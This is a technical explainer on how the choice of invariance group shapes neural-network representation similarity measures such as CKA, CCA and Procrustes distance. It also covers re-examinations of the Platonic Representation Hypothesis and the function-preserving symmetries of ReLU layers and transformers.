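# Which Transformations Leave a Neural Representation Unchanged: Choosing the Invariance Group of a Similarity Measure

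## Representations, transformations and what each transformation preserves

In an artificial neural network, a representation is the pattern of activity that a layer produces for a set of inputs. Each neuron in the layer produces one number per input, called its activation. Researchers compare representations to find out whether networks that started from different random weights develop the same internal organisation, to follow one network through training, to relate artificial networks to recordings from animal brains, or to detect whether someone has reused a model without permission. They use similarity measures, which are formulas that take two representations and return one number.

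A similarity measure gives the same number after certain changes to a representation, such as reordering its neurons. Those changes make up the measure's invariance group. Different measures have different invariance groups and give different results, even on the same pair of networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, call the problem of measuring similarity ill-defined because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture.

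### The activation matrix

Suppose we record the activations of all p neurons in one layer on n inputs, such as the images of a test set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), follows the usual convention of putting these activations in a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Each row contains the layer's activations for one input and can be pictured as a point in a p-dimensional activation space. Each column contains one neuron's activations across all the inputs, which neuroscientists call the neuron's tuning. The classic example is a cell in a cat's visual cortex that responds to edges of one orientation.

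Most of what follows uses a small example in which three inputs give the activations (4,1), (2,2) and (0,0) in a layer of two neurons. Most measures start by centring the activation matrix, which means subtracting each column's mean, here 2 and 1. This gives (2,0), (0,1) and (−2,−1). Centring moves the mean of the points to the origin and preserves the distances between them, which are 2.24 between inputs 1 and 2, 4.12 between 1 and 3, and 2.83 between 2 and 3.

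To compare X with the matrix Y of a second network, the rows must match, so both networks must receive the same inputs. This is easy with images, but language models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and then the rows don't match. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* by keeping only the representation of each prompt's last token.

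The columns are the main difficulty, because the first neuron of one network need not correspond to the first neuron of another. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network and a copy of it whose neurons are in a different order. The two are intuitively identical, but subtracting one matrix from the other does not give zero. In the example, swapping the two neurons puts the copy at a distance of 3.46 from the original (the square root of the summed squared differences). A layer that outputs zero for every input would be closer to the original, at 3.16. If the two layers have different widths, one cannot subtract the matrices at all. Williams and colleagues therefore pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, or reduce both to the same number of principal components (the directions along which the activations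 vary most).

### The groups

The transformations at issue apply one and the same rule to every activation vector, whichever input it came from. When the rule is linear, this amounts to multiplying X on the right by a p-by-p matrix. A measure s is invariant to a set of such matrices if

$$s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y)$$

for every A and B in the set. One may change either representation, or both in different ways, and the score stays put.

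The set must also be a group. According to Williams and colleagues, this means that it contains the identity map, that applying any two members in sequence gives another member, and that every member has an inverse in the set. These conditions let us treat X and Y as the same whenever some member maps X to Y, because they guarantee that Y is then also the same as X, and that if Y is the same as Z, so is X. Deleting a neuron does not qualify, because no map can recover the lost column.

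All the representations that the group can produce from X form its orbit, and an invariant measure gives every representation in the orbit the same score. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), a paper on the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, notes that the larger the group, the fewer quantities stay invariant under it. Representations from two trained networks are almost never in exactly the same orbit, so *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), which maps many models into one shared space, counts two representations as equivalent when a transformed copy of one approximates the other well.

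The smallest group of interest contains only the permutations, the p! ways of reordering p neurons. Swapping the two neurons in the example gives (0,2), (1,0) and (−1,−2). This changes only the neurons' labels, so the distances between the points and each neuron's tuning stay the same.

There are two different ways to enlarge this group. One is to reorder the neurons and also multiply each by its own positive number. The matrices then have the form PD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, derived this group by finding which invertible linear maps before a ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, can be replaced by a linear map after it.

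Multiplying neuron 2 by ten is a member of this group. It turns the example into (2,0), (0,10) and (−2,−10), with distances of 10.2 between inputs 1 and 2, 10.8 between 1 and 3, and 20.1 between 2 and 3. The geometry has changed, since the farthest pair is now inputs 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 3, and the nearest neighbour of input 3 is now input 1 instead of input 2. Neuron 2's tuning is unchanged except for the factor of ten, so it still responds most to input 2 and least to input 3.

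The other way is to add rotations and reflections, which gives the orthogonal maps, all matrices Q with $Q^\top Q = I$. Every permutation matrix meets this condition. As Kornblith and colleagues note, orthogonal maps preserve scalar products and Euclidean distances. Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12), and the distances are still 2.24, 4.12 and 2.83. But the tuning changes. Neuron 1's responses go from 2, 0 and −2 to 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so it now responds equally to inputs 2 and 3. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that, in general, the tuning of the neurons determines the geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry.

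Neither group contains the other. A matrix PD is orthogonal only if every multiplier equals 1, so the groups share only the permutations. Together they generate every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition writes any such map as an orthogonal map, then a separate stretch of each axis, then another orthogonal map. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure invariant to both rotation and per-neuron scaling is invariant to every invertible linear map.

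Isotropic scaling, a milder addition to the orthogonal maps, multiplies all neurons' activations by the same positive number. This scales all distances by that factor and preserves angles and the order of neighbours.

The invertible linear maps include all the transformations described so far. They can stretch some directions and shrink others, but never to zero. They preserve the linear span, the set of patterns over the inputs that a weighted sum of neurons can produce. In the example, neuron 1 plus neuron 2 gives 2, 1 and −3. After the tenfold scaling, weights of 1 and 0.1 give the same three numbers. In a layer of 512 neurons, the per-neuron scalings have 512 free parameters, the orthogonal maps 130,816 and the invertible linear maps 262,144.

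An affine map is a linear map followed by a shift that is the same for every input. Centring removes this shift, but the shift can change the output of a final layer that has no constant term. Klabunde and colleagues therefore ran their comparison of language models both with and without centring.

The last group is the continuous invertible maps whose inverse is also continuous. They can bend activation space but not tear it or glue parts of it together. Suppose we subtract from neuron 2 an amount that depends smoothly on neuron 1 and equals 0 where neuron 1 is 2, 1 where it is 0, and −1 where it is −2. The example becomes (2,0), (0,0) and (−2,0). Neuron 2 is now 0 on all three inputs, and no weighted sum of the new activations can recover its old pattern, yet adding the same amount back undoes the change. These maps preserve only topology, such as whether the set of points that the activations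 trace out as the input varies has one piece or several, and whether it has holes.

### Measures that match the groups

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and another of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the columns of the centred matrices and $p_1$ is the smaller of the two widths, the mean squared correlation is

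$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2}{p_1},$$

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) compares two n-by-n tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the scalar products between every pair of inputs, so that there is no need to pair up neurons. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one reads each of them as a single long vector:

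$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The Procrustes distance is the Frobenius distance between X and Y after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Dividing each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm first also removes uniform scaling, and the distance then ranges from 0 to about 1.41.

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trainable layer and measures the resulting drop in performance, called the stitching penalty. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) explain in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that the experimenter sets the invariance by choosing which maps the connecting layer can learn.

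Stitching two networks together requires a connecting layer. Bansal and colleagues point out that connecting them directly fails even when they differ only in the order of their neurons. If the layer can be any linear map, including one that discards directions, the allowed maps do not form a group. Stitching can then succeed from one network to the other but fail in reverse. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets them say that one representation is better than another.

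Two more measures use the smaller groups. The one-to-one matching distance is the Procrustes distance with permutations in place of rotations. Khosla and Williams extend it to layers of unequal width by allowing a neuron's weight to be split among several partners. To account for per-neuron scaling, Godfrey and colleagues divide each column by its length before searching for the best permutation. They call this measure G-ReLU-Procrustes.

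These measures can disagree widely, as the example shows. Between the original and its 45-degree rotation, CCA and linear CKA both give 1, the top score, and the Procrustes distance is 0, but the one-to-one matching distance is 2.42. Between the original and the copy with neuron 2 multiplied by ten, G-ReLU-Procrustes and CCA both give 1, linear CKA gives 0.49, and the normalised Procrustes distance is 0.735.

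Searching a group of transformations for the best fit, as Procrustes does, yields a proper distance only for some groups. Williams and colleagues prove that the difference left after fitting is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality when every map in the group preserves distances, which restricts the group to orthogonal maps or a subset of them. If a map can stretch the data, fitting X to Y can leave a different remainder than fitting Y to X.

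The remedy is to normalise the activations before aligning them. For invertible linear maps, the normalisation is whitening, which transforms the activations so that all neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening turns the three inputs of the example into an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.41. It would do the same to any three inputs whose activations do not lie on one line, so the perfect CCA score above is only weak evidence that the representations are similar.

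Williams and colleagues also define a partial whitening, controlled by a parameter that runs from 0 (full whitening) to 1 (none). According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the resulting measure is invariant to affine maps at 0 and to uniform scaling at 1. At values in between, it is not invariant even to uniform scaling.

The table lists what every member of each group leaves intact, for centred activations.

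| Group | Tuning of single neurons | Distances | Angles | Neighbour order | Linear span | Topology | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | one-to-one matching distance |
| Permutations with per-neuron scaling | up to a factor | no | no | no | yes | yes | G-ReLU-Procrustes |
| Orthogonal maps | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Procrustes distance |
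| Orthogonal maps with isotropic scaling | no | up to one common factor | yes | yes | yes | yes | linear CKA |
| Invertible linear and affine maps | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | CCA |
| Continuous invertible maps | no | no | no | no | no | yes | mutual information |

Mutual information, in the last row, measures how much knowing one representation reduces uncertainty about the other. It is unchanged by any invertible map, continuous or not. The Geometry Score is a topological measure that counts holes in the cloud of activations, but it estimates them from Euclidean distances between sampled points. The survey lists it as invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, but not to general linear maps.

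Measures in the same row can still give different results, because the group determines only what a measure disregards, not how it weighs the rest. Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven language models of about seven billion parameters each, using four measures that are all invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. On a test of commonsense reasoning, Falcon stood out as unlike the other models under the Procrustes distance and a count of shared nearest neighbours, but much less so under the other two measures. The average rank correlation between the four measures' results was 0.35 on that test and 0.65 on a set of programming problems.

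## How the chosen group fixes what a similarity claim says

### Orbits and the distance between them

Under a given group, every representation belongs to exactly one orbit, and "these two networks have the same representation" means that their activation matrices lie in the same orbit. The meaning of the claim therefore depends on the group. The three-input example and its 45-degree rotation share an orbit under orthogonal maps but not under permutations. The copy with neuron 2 multiplied by ten shares an orbit with the original under per-neuron scaling, but no rotation maps one to the other, even combined with uniform scaling.

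Williams and colleagues turn this yes-or-no question into a distance between orbits. They hold X still, move Y through its whole orbit and keep the smallest distance they find:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{T \in G} \lVert X - YT \rVert_F.$$

This is 0 exactly when X and Y lie in the same orbit. As already noted, it is a proper distance only if G is a group of distance-preserving maps. A short argument shows why. Since T has an inverse in the group and preserves distances, $\lVert X - YT \rVert_F = \lVert XT^{-1} - Y \rVert_F$. Fitting Y to X therefore leaves the same remainder as fitting X to Y. For the triangle inequality, let $T_1$ be the best fit of Y to X and $T_2$ the best fit of Z to Y. Their product is also in the group, though it may not be the best fit of Z to X, so

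$$d(X,Z) \le \lVert X - ZT_2T_1 \rVert_F \le \lVert X - YT_1 \rVert_F + \lVert (Y - ZT_2)T_1 \rVert_F = d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).$$

The last step drops $T_1$ because it preserves distances. Sorting hundreds of networks into clusters relies on the triangle inequality, which guarantees that if networks A and B are both close to C, they are not far from each other. Average CCA correlation and linear CKA can both violate this inequality, but the arccosine of the average CCA correlation satisfies it.

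Linear regression drops these conditions and predicts X from Y with whatever matrix fits best. Its score, R², is the share of X's variance that the prediction captures. Suppose the second network has a single neuron that responds to the three inputs with 2, 0 and −2, just as neuron 1 of the example does. Predicting the example from this neuron gives an R² of 0.85. Multiplying the single neuron by ten doesn't change R², but multiplying neuron 2 of the example by ten lowers it to 0.28. Predicting in the other direction gives an R² of 1. R² stays the same under every invertible linear map of the predicting network's responses, but only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the predicted network's. A high R² therefore supports the claim that A linearly predicts B, but is not enough by itself to show that A and B are the same.

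The group can also be tailored to a particular kind of layer. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image, so its activations form a grid with several channels at each position. If we flatten this grid into one long row of neurons and allow any rotation, scrambling the positions doesn't change the distance. In a toy test with images of handwritten digits, Williams and colleagues found that the flattened distance did not distinguish scrambled pictures from intact ones. Their alternative, which allows rotations of the channels and shifts of the whole image, did.

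### The group as part of the claim

Williams and colleagues let the analyst choose among several groups. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues instead that the group is a property of the hypothesis and so comes before any measurement. On this view, a claim about a representation has four parts: the group G, a space M of objects such as vectors or subspaces, a procedure F that computes one of these objects from the activations, and a predicate P, which is a statement about that object.

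A claim by Arditi and colleagues shows why researchers need to state which object they are describing. They reported that a single direction in activation space controls whether a language model refuses a request. They estimated it as a difference in means, the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. In one experiment they added this vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the activations' component along it, so only the line through it mattered. Both interventions worked, but the first uses a displacement and the second uses a line, and uniform scaling changes only the displacement.

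The procedure and the predicate must respect the group:

$$F(g \cdot X) = g \cdot F(X), \qquad P(g \cdot m) = P(m).$$

Computing the object from the transformed activations must give the same result as transforming the original object, and the transformation must not change whether the statement is true. A difference in means passes for every invertible linear map, because the mean of transformed activations is the transformed mean. The direction of greatest variance fails when neurons are rescaled. In the three-input example it is (1, 0.30). Multiplying neuron 2 by ten should turn it into (1, 3.0), but recomputing it from the new activations gives (1, 9.7).

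Two objects can also be stored as the same list of numbers and still transform differently. A linear probe is a set of weights used to read some property off the activations. If neuron 2 is scaled up tenfold, the probe's weight on it must shrink tenfold to give the same reading, whereas the second component of a displacement, such as a steering vector, grows tenfold. Suppose a probe and a displacement both equal (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. After the scaling they are (1, 0.1) and (1, 10), and their cosine is 0.20. The claim that a probe points the same way as a steering vector is therefore a statement about the representation only if the group contains no such scalings.

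When an analysis has several steps, the least invariant step usually determines which transformations leave the result unchanged. SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards low-variance directions, loses CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps because stretching the space changes which directions have low variance.

The disagreement with Williams and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because a researcher who wants to ignore invertible linear maps can whiten the activations first. The isometry condition therefore restricts how one computes a distance more than what one can claim. The remaining dispute is about where the reason for choosing a group should come from. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* adopts the orthogonal maps as a middle ground, since they remove arbitrary rotations and keep the distances between inputs. That is a good reason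 if the claim is about distances, which itself needs an argument. The architecture also limits the choice, because the group must contain every change that the architecture allows without altering the network's output.

### What a high or a low score supports

If one group contains another, its orbits are unions of the smaller group's orbits, so the minimum distance over the larger group can only be equal or lower. A close match under permutations is therefore strong evidence of similarity, because it implies a match at least as close under rotations and invertible linear maps. A poor match under invertible linear maps is strong evidence of difference, because no rotation or permutation could do better. The other two outcomes are weak evidence. A poor match under permutations may be due only to a rotation, as with the example and its rotated copy, and a close match under invertible linear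 maps leaves distances, angles and the tuning of single neurons undetermined.

This ordering holds when the measures minimise the same quantity. A CKA of 0.8 and a CCA of 0.9 are not comparable, because the two scores are on different scales. Larger groups also need more inputs, because a more flexible map can fit chance patterns in a small sample. For flattened convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues found that the rotation-invariant distance was still rising after they had used all 10,000 test images in a standard image set.

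*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* states that a claim is stronger the larger the group under which it stays true. This rule applies to properties of one representation, and the reverse holds for similarity between two. For example, "these activations span 40 dimensions" stays true under every invertible linear map, while "these two directions are at right angles" stays true only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. A property has to hold for every member of the orbit, so a larger orbit makes the test harder. Two representations count as similar if just one member of the orbit matches, so a larger orbit makes the test easier.

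How close a match must be is a separate decision from which group to use. After the barycentric method rotated a set of supervised vision models into a shared space, ResNet-50, an image classifier, had an average correlation of only 0.53 with the other models. Yet matching images across models by nearest representation still picked the right image out of 5,000 in 87% of cases for ResNet-50. The match is therefore too loose for someone who wants interchangeable activations, but close enough for someone who wants to identify images.

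### Pairs that a measure cannot tell apart

A similarity measure may give a perfect score to two representations that no transformation in its invariance group maps onto each other. This cannot happen with linear CKA, which reaches 1 only when the two tables of scalar products are proportional. In that case, a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling maps one representation onto the other, once we pad the narrower matrix with zeros.

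Neighbour overlap does have accidental matches. It lists the k nearest inputs to each input in each network, takes the share that the two lists have in common, and averages over inputs. Among linear maps, it is invariant in general only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. But suppose a layer has one neuron that responds to the three inputs with 0, 1 and 100. The nearest neighbours of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are inputs 2, 1 and 2 respectively, as in the example. The overlap at k = 1 is therefore perfect, although input 3 has moved far away and no invertible linear map puts the three original points on a line. Such matches depend on the inputs, and a fourth input could break this one.

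*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks similarity criteria by which pairs of representations they accept. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair that passes it also passes the other. From strongest to weakest, the criteria in its main chain require two representations to agree on all distances, on distances up to a common factor, on the order of all distances, on each input's ranking of the others, and on each input's k nearest neighbours. The first corresponds to the orthogonal maps, and the second to the orthogonal maps with uniform scaling. The other three also accept pairs that differ by a nonlinear distortion that keeps the order of all distances. Such pairs have perfect neighbour overlap, but their CKA can be close to zero when the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

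### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis as a test case

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities, such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates this as convergence "up to some transform" and notes that one can make it precise in various ways. The choice of transform determines what evidence would confirm the hypothesis.

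The isometric reading comes from the hypothesis's own mathematics. Huh and colleagues imagine a world in which images and texts record the same events one to one, and consider learners that distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. They show that the scalar products in every such learner approach the same function of how often observations co-occur, plus a constant. The constant cancels in distances, so the learners agree on every distance. Huh and colleagues present this as one candidate for the endpoint. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that real models with different widths and objectives generally cannot agree on absolute distances.

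Allowing uniform scaling gives a more plausible claim, that distances agree up to one common factor. The loosest of the three readings allows any invertible linear map, so that each model's neurons are weighted sums of the other's. Some of the evidence that Huh and colleagues cite supports this reading, such as Merullo and colleagues' finding that one linear projection connects a vision model to a language model well enough to answer questions about images. But when models have more neurons than there are test inputs, this claim can hold for almost any two models, and the comparisons below include models with up to eight times as many neurons as test inputs.

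The main measurement does not directly test any of these readings. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed neighbour overlap. The overlap was higher for more capable language models but reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

Work on the hypothesis in 2025 already suggested that the match depends on certain conditions. Hadgi and colleagues, for example, found weaker alignment for encoders trained only on 3D data unless subspaces were carefully selected. Selecting a subspace discards directions, so it belongs to no group, and similarity measured after the selection is another claim. The re-examinations of 2026 look more closely at the measure itself.

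Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether larger models have higher similarity scores only because they are larger. More neurons per input raise the CKA of unrelated representations. More layers also raise the result, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and recomputed the best score, then moved the zero point to the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the models' representations converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs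 are.

That comparison changes two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They used a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap of minimum spanning trees, which are the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs. After calibration, both this measure and neighbour overlap were above chance for all 204 pairs. They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models, after dividing out overall scale. At a strict setting, where a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 37%, the scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. Stricter weights inevitably lower the scores somewhat, so it is more informative that the scores also stopped rising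 as clearly with model size.

Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the spanning tree is weak evidence of global agreement. They also dispute the calibration. For shuffled pairs, the expected CKA grows with the layers' effective dimension, a count of the directions along which activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 for two layers of effective dimension 100 and about 0.01 for two layers of effective dimension 10. Expected neighbour overlap at k = 10 is about 0.01 for every layer. When one calibrates the best score over many layers, the layers with the highest chance level can set the threshold even if the best score came from other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The trend of calibrated CKA kept its sign when the layer, either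 a middle one or the last, was fixed in advance. It therefore remains open whether distances converge up to a common factor.

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the size of the input pool. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable. In a small pool, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large pool, its neighbours are cars in the same pose in the vision model and captions about the same make in the language model. The overlap held steady only when k grew in proportion to the pool, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. Shi and colleagues attribute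 at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger pool.

The barycentric method gave a more favourable result on a different test. It rotated the representations of separately trained vision and language models into one space, where image-text similarity scores closely tracked human judgements. A rotation can achieve this without making all the distances equal, because a caption only needs to be closer to images that fit it than to those that don't.

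There may also be a simple reason why neighbours agree better than distances. Shi and colleagues prove, for a small idealised model, that learners trained with two contrastive objectives order distances the same way but differ in the distances themselves. When the model's temperature parameter is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 in one learner become 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. No rotation or uniform scaling can undo that change, although every input keeps its neighbours. Simulations of the idealised model confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks that do not meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of them.

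## Symmetries that leave the network's function unchanged

Different weights can give a network the same outputs. Suppose the two neurons of the running example are ReLU neurons with activations (4,1), (2,2) and (0,0), and the next layer adds them, giving 5, 4 and 0. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of neuron 2 by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the activations become (4,10), (2,20) and (0,0), but the outputs are still 5, 4 and 0. The outputs are also unchanged for every other input, because the ReLU of ten times a number is ten times the ReLU of that number.

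Weight changes like this are function-preserving symmetries. They give the analyst a reason, based on the architecture rather than personal preference, to ignore some transformations.

### From symmetries to a minimum group

The argument has four steps:

1. Two weight settings that give the same output for every possible input are the same model.
2. A property of the model therefore has the same value at both settings.
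3. A function-preserving symmetry changes the activations at a given reading point (the place in the network where researchers record them) by some transformation, such as multiplying neuron 2 by ten.
4. A quantity that changes under this transformation is therefore not a property of the model, and a claim about the model needs a group that contains the transformation.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* formally requires the group at each reading point to contain every transformation that a function-preserving symmetry can produce there. The group may also contain other transformations.

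*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applies the same reasoning to practical tools. Hidden activations depend partly on an arbitrary choice of weights, so an anomaly detector that measures distances between activations is sensitive to choices that don't affect the network's outputs.

If two networks compute the same function, a claim about the model must treat their activations as equivalent, but similar activations do not guarantee similar functions. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, corrupted a language model and then trained its layers to match the activations of the intact version, until linear CKA was about 0.99 in each layer. The repaired model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's. Training it to match the original's output probabilities instead brought the perplexity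 back to within about 1%. A network's output also depends on the weights that process its activations, and CKA does not measure those weights.

### Deriving the group from the activation function

Which symmetries exist depends mostly on the activation function σ, which acts on each neuron separately. Let z be the column of weighted sums that a layer computes for one input, so that its activations are h = σ(z). Multiplying the layer's weights and biases by an invertible matrix A turns z into Az. Suppose there is an invertible matrix B such that

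$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Suppose we multiply a layer's pre-activations by an invertible matrix A, and the nonlinearity σ satisfies $\sigma(Ax) = B\sigma(x)$ for some invertible matrix B and every x. The activations then change from h to Bh, and the next layer can undo this if we multiply its weights on the right by $B^{-1}$. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ. They prove that we can make these changes in every layer at once without altering the network's output for any input.

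If a layer has no activation function, so that σ(z) = z, then B = A works for every invertible A, so the group contains all invertible linear maps.

For a ReLU, the group contains exactly the matrices PD, which reorder the neurons and multiply each by its own positive number. To prove this, write the condition for one neuron i:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_{ik} z_k\Big) = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k).$$

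Row i of A has at least one non-zero entry because A is invertible. Suppose it had two or more. The left side has a kink wherever the weighted sum $\sum_k a_{ik} z_k$ crosses zero, and at some of these points every $z_k$ is non-zero. Near such a point, each ReLU on the right equals either $z_k$ or 0, so the right side is linear and has no kink. This is a contradiction, so each row has exactly one non-zero entry. These entries lie in different columns because A is invertible. A therefore reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a non-zero number.

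That number must be positive. If neuron i received $a z_j$ with a negative a, setting $z_j = -1$ and all the other sums to 0 would make the left side positive and the right side 0. Conversely, if every multiplier is positive, ReLU($a z_j$) = a ReLU($z_j$), so the condition holds with B = A.

Godfrey and colleagues' own proof compares derivatives. It covers any activation function σ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. For these functions, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number. The remaining question, for a single neuron, is which multipliers λ have a number μ such that σ(λx) = μσ(x) for every x.

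For the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, setting x = 0 gives 1/2 = μ/2, so μ = 1. Since the sigmoid always increases, λ must also be 1, and only permutations remain. The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so similar reasoning gives permutations and sign flips. The condition allows the next layer to compensate only with a linear map. If that layer has a bias, it can also undo a flipped sigmoid neuron, because sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x).

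Godfrey and colleagues also consider GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its exact symmetry group contains only permutations, but rescaling is an approximate symmetry because GELU and ReLU are nearly equal for large positive or negative inputs. For standard normal inputs x and a large multiplier λ, GELU(λx) differs from λGELU(x) by about 0.127λ. Typical activations are about 0.65λ, so the error is about a fifth.

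### One function and many CKA scores

The requirement has a direct consequence for linear CKA after a ReLU. Let X be the centred activations of the example and Y the version with neuron 2 multiplied by ten. Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 20 \\ 20 & 200 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 20 & 20 \end{pmatrix},$$

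and linear CKA is 868 / √(76 × 40,864), the 0.49 given earlier. These two networks give the same output for every input. Other multipliers give other scores. As the multiplier grows from 1 without limit, CKA goes from 1 towards 0.46, so every score in between belongs to some pair of networks that compute the same function. CCA gives 1 for every multiplier and any set of inputs.

Armenta ran a similar check on commonly used measures. He permuted and rescaled the neurons of pretrained image classifiers in ways that provably preserve the function, then used each measure to compare the original activations with the transformed ones. Of the eight measures that returned a value, none gave the score for an exact match. Unmodified CCA and a weighted variant would have.

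To make a claim about a ReLU layer's function, the analyst needs a similarity measure that is invariant to per-neuron scalings. If the measure is also invariant to rotations, it is invariant to every invertible linear map, because rotations and per-neuron scalings together generate all such maps.

### The minimum depends on the reading point

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. To rotate the stream, we multiply everything the layers add to it by a rotation, and undo the rotation wherever a layer takes the stream as input. The rotation must be the same at every layer because all the outputs go into one sum.

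Whether the next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation of the activations depends on the normalisation before that layer. RMSNorm divides an activation vector by its root mean square, which a rotation leaves unchanged. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so it can lose information after some rotations. It turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), but if we first rotate (2, 0) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 1.41), subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0). Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore allows every orthogonal map under RMSNorm, but under LayerNorm only those that keep the vector of all ones fixed. Both normalisations also remove uniform scaling.

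A learned gain, with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, usually follows RMSNorm. Han calls the rotation symmetry approximate when there is such a gain, while Karasan treats it as exact. Karasan's version holds if a linear map comes directly after the gain, because one can move the multipliers into that map and set the gain to 1 before rotating. Han's caveat applies if the gain has to keep its trained values.

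Attention queries and keys allow far more such transformations. An attention head takes the scalar product of a query vector from one token with the key vector of another. If we multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, every scalar product stays the same. For example, the query (1,1) has scalar products of 1 and 2 with the keys (1,0) and (1,1). Taking Λ = diag(1, 0.1) changes the query to (1, 0.1) and the keys to (1,0) and (1,10), which leaves both products unchanged but reduces the cosine between the two keys from 0.71 to 0.10.

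*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* applies this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by discarding stored keys that have a high cosine with other keys. KeyDiff can discard different keys under two weight settings that compute the same function. The paper instead proposes measuring the distance between two keys as the mean squared difference between their scalar products with the model's actual queries. In the example, which has a single query, this distance is 1 before and after the change.

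Many language models use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This shrinks the group, because Λ must commute with all the rotations. If every pair rotates at a different speed, Λ can only rotate and scale each pair separately, so a 64-dimensional head has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. The scalings can differ between pairs, so Λ can still change the cosines between keys without changing the function.

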